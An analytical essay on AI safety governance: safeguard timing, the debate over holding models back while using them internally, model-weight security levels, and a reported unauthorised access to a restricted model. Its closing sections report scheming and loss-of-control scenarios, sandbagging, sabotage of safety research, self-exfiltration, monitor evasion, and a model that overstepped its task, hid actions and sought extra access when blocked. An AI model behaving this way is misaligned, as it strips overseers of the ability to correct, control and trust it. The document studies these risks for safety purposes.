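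Even a developer that had promised to plan ahead found it hard. In 2023 Anthropic committed to define each safety level, including tests for warning signs, before training models at the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its Level 3 protections but had not published the detailed warning tests for Level 4. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a later revision.

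A developer needs only a rough forecast of what its models could do to start preparing safeguards. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reports that in December 2025 the company was planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk, and was preparing several layers of safeguards. A developer that overestimates the risk spends money early, but one that underestimates it may have a dangerous model with no safeguards ready.

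The money could still be wasted, but that is less likely for a safeguard needed against many different dangers. In the earlier example of a $10 million safeguard and a $20 million delay, waiting was cheaper for a danger with a one-in-four chance of appearing. But some safeguards cover several dangers at once. Secure weights, for example, would keep thieves from using any of four dangerous abilities. If each ability independently has a one-in-four chance of appearing, the chance that at least one appears is 1 − (3/4)⁴, or about 68 percent. Waiting then costs about $20.5 million on average, roughly twice as much as building early.

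Real abilities tend to arrive together, so the 68 percent is too high. But a competitor would want a leading model's weights even if the model had none of the four abilities. A developer likewise needs monitoring to detect unauthorised actions, whatever skills the model uses to take them.

The objection about testing is harder to answer, though it affects some safeguards much more than others.

| Safeguard | Does the design depend on which ability appears? | Can the developer test it before training? |
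|---|---|---|
| Security of the weights | Very little | Yes, by having experts attack the systems |
| Monitoring of the model's actions | Somewhat | Partly, on older models that may be worse at evading it |
| Filtering of training data | Yes | Partly, on smaller models |
| Misuse classifiers | Yes | Partly, on older models that may not give the dangerous answers |

Misuse classifiers are the best candidates for waiting, since they depend heavily on the model's abilities and, unlike filtering, can come after training.

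A developer can also build safeguards while the model trains. If a safeguard takes six weeks to build, postponing the run and holding back the finished model both delay the release by six weeks, whereas building the safeguard during a run that lasts for months may not delay it. Early checkpoints are worth little to a thief, so even the security of the weights needn't be complete on the first day. This is a good argument against postponing a run for every unfinished safeguard. It doesn't apply to work on the training data, and it is risky for the computing cluster, which engineers would have to secure while the run was using it. The developer would also have to be willing to stop an expensive run if the security work fell behind.

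## The case against delaying public release while internal use goes on

METR wants developers to act earlier, but it does not object to testing a model before release and holding it back if necessary. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an AI Futures Project blog post from about the end of June 2026, is more opposed to holding models back. It argues that a developer may do more harm by keeping a model from the public while using it internally than by releasing it.

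The AI Futures Project is a small research nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and then take over the world. The post appeared on the group's secondary blog, which is for niche or unpolished pieces. Reletter's newsletter directory entry, *AI Futures Research Notes*, lists Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland as the blog's writers, so one of them presumably wrote the post. It gives the author's own views rather than the organisation's, and he warned that he could easily change his mind.

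### How an internal model shapes its successor

The post is mainly about two disasters. In the first, an AI with goals that no human chose takes control of the world. In the second, an AI takes control on behalf of one person or a small group. The author reduces both to a cycle of two steps:

1. The developer deploys a model internally. Employees use it, and it can do AI research by itself. It helps to develop a more capable successor, "AI++".
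2. The developer releases AI++ to the public. If AI++ has both the desire and the ability to take over, it does. If not, the developer deploys it internally and the cycle starts again.

A safety test just before release may come too late, even though the disaster happens in the second step. The goals of AI++ depend on the first step, when the earlier model did the research that produced it. If that model had the wrong goals, AI++ probably has them too, and by then it may be too capable for a release test to stop. It might behave well during the test, or outmanoeuvre the people who want to delay it. It might be so useful that competition between companies or countries forces its release. It could also escape, or thieves could steal the weights and release it.

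In *AI 2027*, a misaligned model named Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds Agent-5, which is also misaligned. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. One of its successors kills humanity in 2030, long after anyone could have intervened.

A scenario can show how the steps fit together, but it isn't evidence that they will happen. Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that many of the details were individually unlikely. He also gave later dates than the scenario does, with a median forecast of about 2035 for an AI that beats top experts at nearly every cognitive task. Kokotajlo's median was 2030. The argument also depends on the model doing most of the research itself. A model that helps human engineers write code has much less influence over its successor's goals, so the argument applies better to future models than to those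 that developers held back in 2026.

The cycle shows that a test before release comes too late to be the main protection. It does not show that delaying release does harm, because an internal model can shape its successor whether or not the public has a copy. Showing harm requires a second argument about the internal-public gap, which is the difference in capability between a developer's best internal model and the best model the public can use.

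### What a wide gap costs

The same delay produces a wider gap between internal and public models as research speeds up. Suppose the length of task that a developer's best model can handle doubles every four months. If the public's model is two months behind, the internal model can handle tasks about 1.4 times as long. If AI-assisted research cuts the doubling time to one month, a two-month delay means the internal model can handle tasks four times as long.

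The first problem with a wide gap between internal and public models is that the public and the government learn late what AI can do. In *AI 2027*, only the leading company and a few senior officials see the most rapid progress, and the author thinks this contributes to the failure to act. A milder case came in November 2026, when Axios reported, from more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI were struggling to control unreleased models. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* says these models were reportedly far more capable than the public ones. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that insiders were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* recounts that members of Congress called for oversight after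 the Axios article appeared. Their information came from employees who chose to talk to a journalist.

Many AI researchers expect more of this secrecy. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear answer about whether companies would release models that can do AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and only 20 percent expected a public release. One participant called internal-only use a big risk factor "because there's just less information". Others thought commercial pressure, leaks and a culture of boasting would work against secrecy.

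General release gives outsiders only part of the information they lack. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes unreleased models from internally deployed ones, which it defines as models doing privileged work inside a laboratory. A model can be both public and internally deployed. Outsiders can test the public version, but they won't know how much autonomy the model has on the developer's own systems unless the developer tells them.

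The second objection is that delay can concentrate power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a "winner takes all" dynamic. A company with the best model uses it to automate research, which makes its next model better, and competitors without access fall further behind. The company can build up economic and political power without outsiders noticing. It then has a reason to release less, because selling the model would help its competitors.

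Estimates of how much Claude Mythos Preview sped up Anthropic's own research differ widely. The forum post *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export* gives two figures: an informal one of around four times, from employees, and one of 1.55 times, from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. In four months of exclusive use, a developer would do about six months' work at Greenblatt's rate, or sixteen months' work at the employees' rate. Greenblatt's figure implies a useful lead, but one that competitors could still overcome.

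Companies also have an ordinary business reason to hoard models. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* suggests that a company with a narrow lead might earn more by keeping its best model and using it to build products that competitors can't match, though it concedes that this would probably destroy the company's income from selling access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the idea in an interview that the article quotes, saying of the technology, "I want to put that in everyone's hands," and calling concentration of power with AI "terrifying". But Altman has an interest in selling access, and OpenAI has since held models back.

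Delaying public release also leaves outside researchers and defenders with weaker tools. *Model access for third parties*, a 2026 forum post, lists people who need the same access as a developer's own staff, including groups working on defence against cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on ways to detect secret data centres. But a general release may not give them what they need, because the public gets the model with its safeguards on and some research requires a version without them. One researcher commented on the post that cybersecurity safeguards on released Claude models had been "a huge issue" for work on controlling AI systems.

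The last drawback of delay appears when it ends. If developers release many small improvements, people can deal with the problems of each before the next arrives. If a developer keeps several generations to itself and then releases the newest, people face all the problems at once. This is a reasonable argument for gradual public exposure, since some faults appear only in real use. *Why we should regulate AI before deployment*, from the European think tank CFG, notes that Microsoft's Bing chatbot made threats, and that users got round ChatGPT's restrictions within a day of its release despite thorough testing. CFG uses these examples to argue for regulation before release. Gradual exposure is a good way to learn while the failures are small, as Bing's were, but it is less attractive if the first public failure could be a wave of attacks on hospitals.

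### What the author concedes

The author doesn't claim that early release is safe for every purpose. His main concession is about catastrophic misuse, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons, and his answer to that risk depends on the period.

| Period | Effect of delaying public release on catastrophic misuse | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Short term (weeks to months) | Probably reduces it | Fewer people can use the first dangerous models |
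| Medium term | Unclear | Release helps attackers, but it also reveals the risks and lets more defenders prepare |
| Long term | Probably increases it, though not certainly | The worst weapons may come from future superintelligent systems, so general preparedness may matter more than specific defences |

His medium and long term together cover roughly one to five years, because he expects AI to change fast. He concludes that public release looks good given most people's beliefs and values, unless they care only about human misuse over the next weeks or months. The long-term judgement is the most speculative, since it concerns weapons nobody has invented, while the short-term benefit of delay is easier to believe.

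He also describes a strategy that might reduce misuse more than early release would. Developers could permanently keep public models some distance behind the frontier and give defenders the better ones. This would be expensive and require years of discipline. If the capability of public models later jumped anyway, society might be worse prepared than if those models had improved gradually.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theory paper, supports part of this strategy. It compares releasing the newest model to everyone at once with releasing it to defenders first, which leaves attackers one generation behind and lets defenders start building protection before attackers are ready. With the paper's chosen settings, early release to defenders cuts the frequency of attacks by about a quarter, from 0.34 to 0.26, and improves the defender's welfare score from −13.22 to −9.47. The benefit depends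 on the capability gap between the two sides, not on how capable the newest model is.

That gap is between defenders and attackers, whereas the AI Futures author worries about the gap between the developer and everyone else. Giving defenders early access to a model widens the first gap and slightly narrows the second. Keeping the model entirely inside the company widens the second gap and does nothing for outside defenders. The paper therefore supports a limited release much more than keeping the model purely internal.

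The author thinks the biggest drawback of public release is plausibly that it speeds up competitors' research. Other companies can use the model to automate their own work or train their models on its answers (distillation). Dangerous AI might then arrive sooner, and a careful leading company would have less time to slow down before others caught up. He guesses that the benefits of release still outweigh this drawback.

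He suggests that developers could block the use of public models for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do. Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1, Anthropic's public model, is the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5.1, with extra safeguards covering biology, cybersecurity and the development of AI models. But such a block undermines part of his case, because if Anthropic's staff can use the model for AI research and the public can't, the gap between them remains in the ability his two-step cycle depends on. The block may also stop outside safety researchers, who he hoped would use public models to automate their work.

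### The recommendation, and what it would require

The author tentatively advises against delaying a public release "unless you also slow down AI development and internal deployment." This advice counts against a hold that applies only to outside customers. If a model can automate AI research, or nearly can, he would go further and have the company release it publicly before using it for internal research. He admits that internal use might help a developer assess a model's alignment, but would prefer to try the model first on lower-stakes work. Anthropic's planned 14-day wait before using a new model in research is a small step in this direction, though it doesn't require a public release during the wait.

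He applies the rule to Mythos Preview and tentatively believes Anthropic should have released the model soon after training. He thinks models at that level pose little risk of a global catastrophe, and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, has published a similar judgement. But Anthropic held the model back because it feared more cyberattacks, which can do serious damage without being a global catastrophe. Someone could accept his estimate and still think it was worth waiting a few months to allow time for repairs.

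His other examples include the US government's export controls on Claude Fable, which, according to Xataka, made Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for almost three weeks in June. He thinks the controls may also have delayed some internal use, but not development. He has similar doubts about laws that attach safety duties to public release, though he is "far from confident" that such policies do net harm. He also accepts that delaying release could be a first step towards delaying internal use, and asks people who support delays for that reason to admit this, at least to themselves.

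The recommendation leaves plenty of room for slowing down. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) gives nearly opposite advice on timing. Considering the interests of people who already exist, he finds that under many assumptions it is best to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. If the two-step cycle is right, such a pause helps only when the model also stops researching its successor. Bostrom also worries that badly designed pauses could do more harm than good.

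### Other advocates of wider access

Some critics of restricted access worry about politics and security today, and their case doesn't depend on an AI takeover. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, blames both Anthropic and the federal government for a "heavy-handed approach" to Mythos in *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. It says that limiting access gives a few powerful companies control of AI, reduces transparency and competition, and takes money and attention that should go to making society's computer systems harder to attack.

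The second complaint applies only partly to the Mythos hold, since Anthropic used the hold to help partners repair software. It applies more to a hold during which nobody outside the company gets the model. If comparable models will soon be available elsewhere, better-defended systems will be useful for longer than any restriction.

Schneier and Lie (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, argue that a private company's internal judgement should not be the only control on a technology that can find thousands of exploitable flaws, and that the company should not be able to limit society's choices about its own security. They object to a company acting alone, so their argument applies equally to a reckless release. It does not rule out a hold ordered by a public authority.

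### Whether a limited release is enough

A limited release might preserve most of the benefits of general release while keeping the model from most criminals. The AI Futures author accepts that a limited release would bring some benefit to selected researchers, policymakers and businesses, but guesses that most of the benefits would be lost. He thinks general release teaches people more about a model's true abilities and makes society as a whole more aware of them.

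The response to Mythos Preview suggests that he underestimates limited release. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that companies with early access warned that the model could undermine the security of critical US infrastructure, after which officials in the Trump administration showed interest in reducing AI risks. *AI needs a report card, not a Washington* (Pethokoukis, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says that Vice President Vance summoned the heads of AI companies to discuss how to protect small-town banks, hospitals and water utilities. All this happened without a general release, but it depended on Anthropic announcing what the model could do and letting outsiders confirm it. A company that wanted to keep an advantage might not do that.

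Limited release is a weaker check on the developer than public release. Google first offered its Gemini 4 Argon model only to selected cybersecurity workers, and Xataka points out that Google published the test results itself, with little independent verification. The developer also chooses the partners, so it decides which outsiders become more powerful. A limited release can give defenders and governments much of what they need, but it does far less to spread power. Giving independent researchers access would help with verification, and *Model access for third parties* suggests that this would add little risk if the researchers were far fewer than the employees who already had access.

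### Biological weapons

The case for early public release is weakest for biological weapons. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models open-weight releases, cites two questions from earlier work by Shevlane and Dafoe on publishing AI research: whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, and whether defenders can absorb it and deploy a fix. A software company can often send a fix to millions of computers within days, but a new vaccine has to be developed, tested and manufactured, and then people have to take it. Giving more defenders access to a model may not shorten that process enough, so the short-term benefit of delay could last for years.

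The author agrees that the balance between attack and defence is probably worse for defenders in biology than in cybersecurity. But he thinks a model can refuse dangerous biological requests without hurting defenders much. If so, the developer can release the model without delay and withhold only its help with those requests.

Refusals do hinder scientists. Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хората?*, a Bulgarian account of a *TIME* article, reports that many chatbots won't identify which mutations make the COVID virus spread more easily. James Diggans, who oversees biosecurity at the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, finds this frustrating but right. In April 2026, OpenAI took another route with GPT-Rosalind, a biology model offered only to approved customers. Legitimate researchers get the stronger tool, while everyone else keeps using general models that refuse. That arrangement preserves most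 of the gradual exposure that the author wants, but only if the refusals work and the model stays on the developer's computers, and neither condition holds reliably for an open-weight model.

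## Whether a held-back model can be kept from thieves and unauthorised users

Outsiders can defeat a hold by stealing the model's weights, getting into a system where it is already running, or stealing the methods behind it and training their own. These losses differ in what the intruder gains and whether the developer can stop it.

| Loss | What the intruder gets | Can the developer end it? | Do misuse classifiers help? |
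|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | A complete copy to run or retrain anywhere | No | No |
| Unauthorised use | Answers, for as long as the access lasts | Yes, once it notices | Yes, if they cover that system |
| Theft of methods | Help with training a similar model | No | No |

### What each loss gives the intruder

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), explains why a model's weights are an attractive target. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a thief who has the weights avoids that expense. The thief would still need computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief would also need to know the model's structure, but might be able to work it out from the weights.

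Misuse classifiers run on the developer's servers, so they don't stop a thief from misusing stolen weights elsewhere. A model's trained refusals are part of the weights, but Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, warned that thieves could have them "trained off". The better classifiers Anthropic was waiting for in November 2026 will make a general release safer, but they would not hinder anyone who had already stolen the model.

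An unauthorised user is in a weaker position than a thief because the model stays on someone else's machines. The developer can close the account or shut the model down, and may have a record of every request. But the developer can't take back the answers, which with a model like Claude Mythos Preview might include working attacks on software flaws that nobody has fixed. An intruder who collects enough answers can also use them to train an imitation of the model. RAND lists this as a way to steal a model, and recommends limiting the number of requests each login can make.

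Methods are the hardest of the three to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A few lines of code or a short conversation can give one away. The thief still has to find the data and computing power to train a model, which takes time and may not work. But the developer can't make a competitor forget what it has learned, and the same methods may improve every model the competitor trains afterwards. Holding back the finished model doesn't protect the methods, because the developer's staff knew them before the model existed.

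### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

The best-documented failure of access control during a hold involved Mythos Preview. Anthropic began a limited release of the model on 7 April 2026. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day the release began and had used the model regularly since. They reportedly got in through the environment of an Anthropic contractor. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), Bloomberg relied on an unnamed source and documents, and the group supported its claim with screenshots and a live demonstration.

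Anthropic said it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorised access" through an outside vendor's environment. It had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that environment. The group didn't need the weights to use the model, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it took them.

The group described itself as curious. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cited Bloomberg's finding that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks, and reported on 23 April that the group still had access. Later that month, VKTR noted that Anthropic had not said whether it had cut the group off.

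A developer can end unauthorised use only after noticing it. Anthropic's statement refers to a report, which suggests that the company learned of the problem from journalists, although it may have known earlier and said nothing. Either way, the group had access for at least two weeks to a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public. The limited release came only about two months before the general release of Fable 5.

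David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, blamed the number of partners. Thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access, he said, so a leak "was bound to happen". This is a fair warning about limited releases in general, but it doesn't quite fit the reported facts, because the weak point was a contractor working with Anthropic that nobody has identified as one of the partners. A developer that keeps a model entirely internal may still employ contractors, so having no partners would not necessarily have prevented the incident. Lindner also guessed, without offering direct evidence, that China must already have breached the model if a random online group could.

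### RAND's security levels

Protecting the weights takes much more than controlling accounts. RAND interviewed about 30 experts for its 2024 report and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing employees and tampering with equipment before delivery. It also defined five security levels, based on which attackers each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers of security | Examples of what it adds |
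|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified | Multifactor login, standard security products |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Not specified | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Two | Few people with access, and only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Four | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
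| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Eight | Storage on a completely isolated network |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. Extra effort in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. For example, perfect software won't stop an employee who accepts a bribe. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed sharply about the highest. Some thought SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible".

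Developers have improved since then, but probably not enough to stop a determined state. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group on SL5, estimated in the May talk *Security* that most leading developers were finishing SL2 or settling into SL3, and perhaps a few were starting on SL4. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay written after the Mythos Preview incident, put them at roughly SL3 with some SL4 measures. Anthropic, for example, allows only approved programs to run on certain systems and limits the flow of outgoing data, though it enforces that limit in the network, while SL4 requires enforcing it in hardware.

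Both figures are outsiders' estimates, since developers don't publish an audited level. They are compatible with Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), which describes a goal of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" and adds that the company can't guarantee any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers.

The attackers that SL3 security is not designed to stop have the strongest reason to steal a held-back model. A state's hackers, for example, could use a model that finds unknown flaws in every major operating system. If the SL3 estimate is right, Anthropic was keeping Mythos Preview from the public, including many people who could have done little with it, while its security was not designed to stop the most dangerous thieves.

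### Whether anyone has stolen a frontier model

RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The models were from Meta, in 2023, and the French company Mistral, in 2024. No one appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Known security failures at these companies have been less serious. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several, including a reported 2023 breach in which a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed information about Mythos Preview before announcing it and, later that month, published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. None of these failures exposed a model, though some of the information may be useful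 to competitors.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Intrusions by skilled groups also tend to go undiscovered for years. A duty to report thefts would make the lack of confirmed cases stronger evidence, at least that developers had detected none. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a policy proposal from June, includes the unauthorised removal of a model's weights in its definition of a critical safety incident.

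### How long stronger security takes to build

The most detailed plan for reaching the highest level comes from the SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit that Thiergart helps lead. Security engineers from leading AI companies contribute to its work. In March 2026 it published a first draft of its requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

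Under this plan, the developer trains and uses its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside that network, the weights sit in smaller enclaves that run only approved code. Physical equipment limits how much data can leave an enclave, which works because the weights of a large model are so much bigger than its answers. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the outgoing connection carries 100 kilobytes a second. Copying the weights through it would take about 230 days, while a page of text would pass almost instantly. (RAND's experts argued about limits of this kind. Some thought they would be very useful, and others thought they would fail to stop thieves while getting in the way of legitimate work.)

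Thiergart and colleagues think SL5 is achievable by 2028 or 2029 if developers start now. They concentrate on the parts that need years of preparation:

- Buildings need controlled entrances and shielding against signals that leak from the equipment, and a developer can't add these to an ordinary data centre at short notice.
- AI chips need to protect the weights even from the computer they are plugged into. Chip makers take years to develop such features, so a developer has to ask for them while the chips are still being designed.
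- Staff with the most access need much deeper background checks, and it isn't clear that a private company can do these well enough without the government.

The aim is for developers to be able to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. Those six months are in addition to the years of preparation, and they alone are longer than any 2026 hold whose length is known.

Progress on some components has been slow. In 2024, RAND's experts agreed that confidential computing, which keeps data protected inside the chip while the chip is working on it, was feasible in the near term and would be a major improvement. Two years later, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organisations, still listed it fourth among the most important unfinished work. The paper also called for public money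 for measures that no single company can justify commercially. Several of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells AI security services and could profit from these recommendations, as the paper discloses. But the Task Force and RAND also expect the highest level to require government help.

Protecting methods could take just as long. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that keeping them from the most capable states might require isolated buildings and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication between staff. Some of this could take years to prepare. The measures would also change researchers' daily work, and researchers may resist that more than they would a more secure data centre.

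According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company planned to finish the first phase of a small prototype of an extremely secure research environment by 15 May 2026. It moved the date to 30 September so that staff could work on more general improvements. In May it also said it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed".

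By October Anthropic was more positive. It had built the prototype, mostly to find out how much the isolation would slow people down, and had done less on physical security. It planned to start running some models in isolated environments soon. By 1 July 2027 it aims to have completed a "strong majority" of the general improvements on its list. Yet in the same roadmap Anthropic says it is plausible that its systems could do the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027. The models that most need protection could therefore arrive months before Anthropic finishes this work, and a year or more before anyone reaches SL5.

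Some security work is faster. Within weeks, a developer can repair known flaws, remove unnecessary access and watch contractors more closely, and Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run partly to do work of this kind. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had also begun strengthening security for its weights when its latest model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet require it. Smaller companies are less able to do this. Painter described a developer with about 30 employees that might have to move all of them from research to security.

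### The risk of theft during a hold

Nobody outside the companies knows how likely a theft is, so these figures are only illustrative. If thieves had a 2 percent chance each month of stealing a model's weights, their chance of succeeding at least once would be about 7 percent (1 − 0.98³·⁵) over the three and a half months between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, and about 22 percent (1 − 0.98¹²) over 12 months.

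Holding the model back does not create this risk, but does not by itself reduce it either. The 12-month figure is the same whether the public gets access immediately, after three and a half months, or never.

A hold could make theft less likely if the developer used it to isolate the model. Serving the public requires a system that is always online, which limits how far a developer can cut the weights off from the outside world. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a developer could keep running a model for users at SL5 at all. A model that only a few employees use is easier to isolate, and having no outside users leaves fewer answers for an imitator to collect. Mythos Preview didn't get the full benefit because Anthropic served it to about 50 organisations from April.

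The assumption of a constant 2 percent is also too simple. If a state already has a way in, the real figure is close to 100 percent, and if the developer's defences are much better than outsiders believe, it may be close to zero. The chance can also rise during a long hold if the developer doesn't keep improving its security. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it at 10 hours in 2026, down from 9.7 months in 2022.

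Suppose that better security halves the monthly chance to 1 percent. The 12-month risk is then about 11 percent if the security is in place from the start, compared with 22 percent without it. If engineers finish it at the end of a hold of three and a half months, the risk is about 14 percent. Improvements that take a few months therefore keep most of their benefit even if work starts only when the hold begins. The security needed to stop a capable state takes years to build, so a developer that starts when the hold begins will not finish until long after it ends.

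## What can go wrong while a model is used only inside its developer

Even if nobody steals a held-back model, the developer's own staff and systems usually go on using it. In 2025, Stix and colleagues expected this internal deployment to become more common and thought some models might never reach customers. They were writing mostly about future systems, and they acknowledged that outsiders knew very little about how companies used their existing models.

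### Two scenarios of lasting harm

One of the two scenarios in their report is loss of control. It begins when a developer fails to notice that its model is scheming, meaning that the model covertly and strategically pursues goals the developer did not intend. The developer uses the model for AI research, perhaps even in place of human safety researchers. This work gives the model access to code, computing power and the training of later models, and it uses each of these to gain more access. If it also does the safety research, it can influence the work most likely to expose it.

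In the other scenario, the model may follow its instructions exactly, but the company uses it to build up power unnoticed through the "winner takes all" dynamic. Governments have had no chance to prepare, and democratic institutions weaken, gradually or suddenly.

Withholding the model from the public does not prevent either scenario, because neither involves a thief or a malicious customer. A hold could make the second scenario worse, for the reasons the AI Futures Project gives about the gap between internal and public models. However, both scenarios depend on models that can do much of the research themselves, and in November 2026 Amodei still said that models could not build their successors without human help.

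Stix and colleagues deliberately left out other dangers, including misuse by people. The incidents of 2026 mostly fall among these omitted dangers. The models involved harmed other organisations while working on tasks somebody had given them, and no one has shown that the models had a long-term plan.

### How internal models differ from public ones

A developer's internal model may be much more dangerous than the one the developer sells, even if both have the same weights. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the two in three respects.

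| | Public model | Internal model |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Trained refusals, content filters and limits on use | Often fewer safeguards; may be able to run code, start training runs and change experimental code |
| Access | Customers send requests through an interface that logs and limits them | Some staff can rewrite the model's standing instructions or connect it to other tools and models |
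| Tasks | Serving customers, with little access to the company's own data | AI research, analysis of detailed user data, business strategy |

A public chatbot's mistake is usually a bad answer, but an internal model with the permissions in the table could start the wrong training run or damage code that other systems depend on. An employee could also cause harm with it, deliberately or through careless instructions. Sometimes one model directs several others with little human supervision, and the group may behave in ways that none of the models does alone.

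Internal models also change more often than released ones. Customers need a stable product, so a company has a reason to release distinct versions and keep each one unchanged for a while. It can adjust an internal model continuously, so a safety assessment from Monday may not describe the model staff are using on Friday.

Companies have a sensible reason to allow fewer safeguards internally, because they know who the users are. A few thousand identifiable employees are much less likely to include a criminal than millions of anonymous customers. This lowers the risk of misuse, but not the risk that the model takes harmful actions by itself. For that risk, the model's extra permissions matter more than who is using it.

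The comparison is also general, and individual companies may be stricter. For instance, Anthropic did not let Claude Mythos Preview manage access controls on its systems.

### Mythos Preview inside Anthropic

Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a held-back model in ordinary internal use. Anthropic staff had an early version from 24 February 2026, six weeks before any outside partner. According to the company's April system card, signs of unusual ability had already appeared during training. Anthropic arranged its 24-hour alignment review to get some assurance that the model would not damage internal infrastructure.

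Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that staff then used the model heavily for coding, for producing data and as an autonomous agent. It worked on research, model training, security and the safeguards for released models, sometimes without frequent human involvement. It could do many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days, though not always reliably.

The same document sets out six ways in which a model with this much access could make a later catastrophe more likely:

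1. It does safety research slightly worse than it could, across many projects ("sandbagging").
2. It undermines particular pieces of safety research.
3. It hides weaknesses in code for a future misaligned model to use.
4. It corrupts the training data of future models.
5. It copies itself out of the company and operates independently.
6. It keeps itself running inside the company without authorisation.

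The first four would do most of their damage through later models, much as in the loss-of-control scenario. Mythos Preview had the opportunity to do most of these things, so Anthropic could not rule them out by citing limited permissions. It relied instead on estimates of how likely the model was to attempt such an action and how likely an attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security.

Heavy use makes even small probabilities important. Suppose a model attempts something seriously harmful in one task out of 100,000, and monitoring misses one attempt in 100. One task in 10 million then ends in harm, so a company running a million tasks a day would have a case every ten days on average. These figures are invented; Anthropic published no such rates. Multiplying the two rates may also understate the risk, because a model that is good at hacking is probably better at getting past monitoring,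 and a scheming model would act when it was least likely to be caught.

Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be its best-aligned model so far, but the model sometimes took actions it should not have in order to finish a difficult task. In rare cases, earlier versions concealed what they had done. When blocked during training, the model sometimes tried to gain more access within its test environment. Anthropic thought none of this pointed to a hidden long-term goal. It judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models."

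Anthropic also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. For example, it screens practice tasks for flaws that could reward bad behaviour, but it missed some until the model had already trained on them. Anthropic did not think the errors were dangerous at Mythos Preview's level of ability, but said the same standard of care would be insufficient for more capable models. According to the system card, it found some of the problems in its safety processes only after using the model internally. This is a reason to value internal use as a test, but also to limit it at first.

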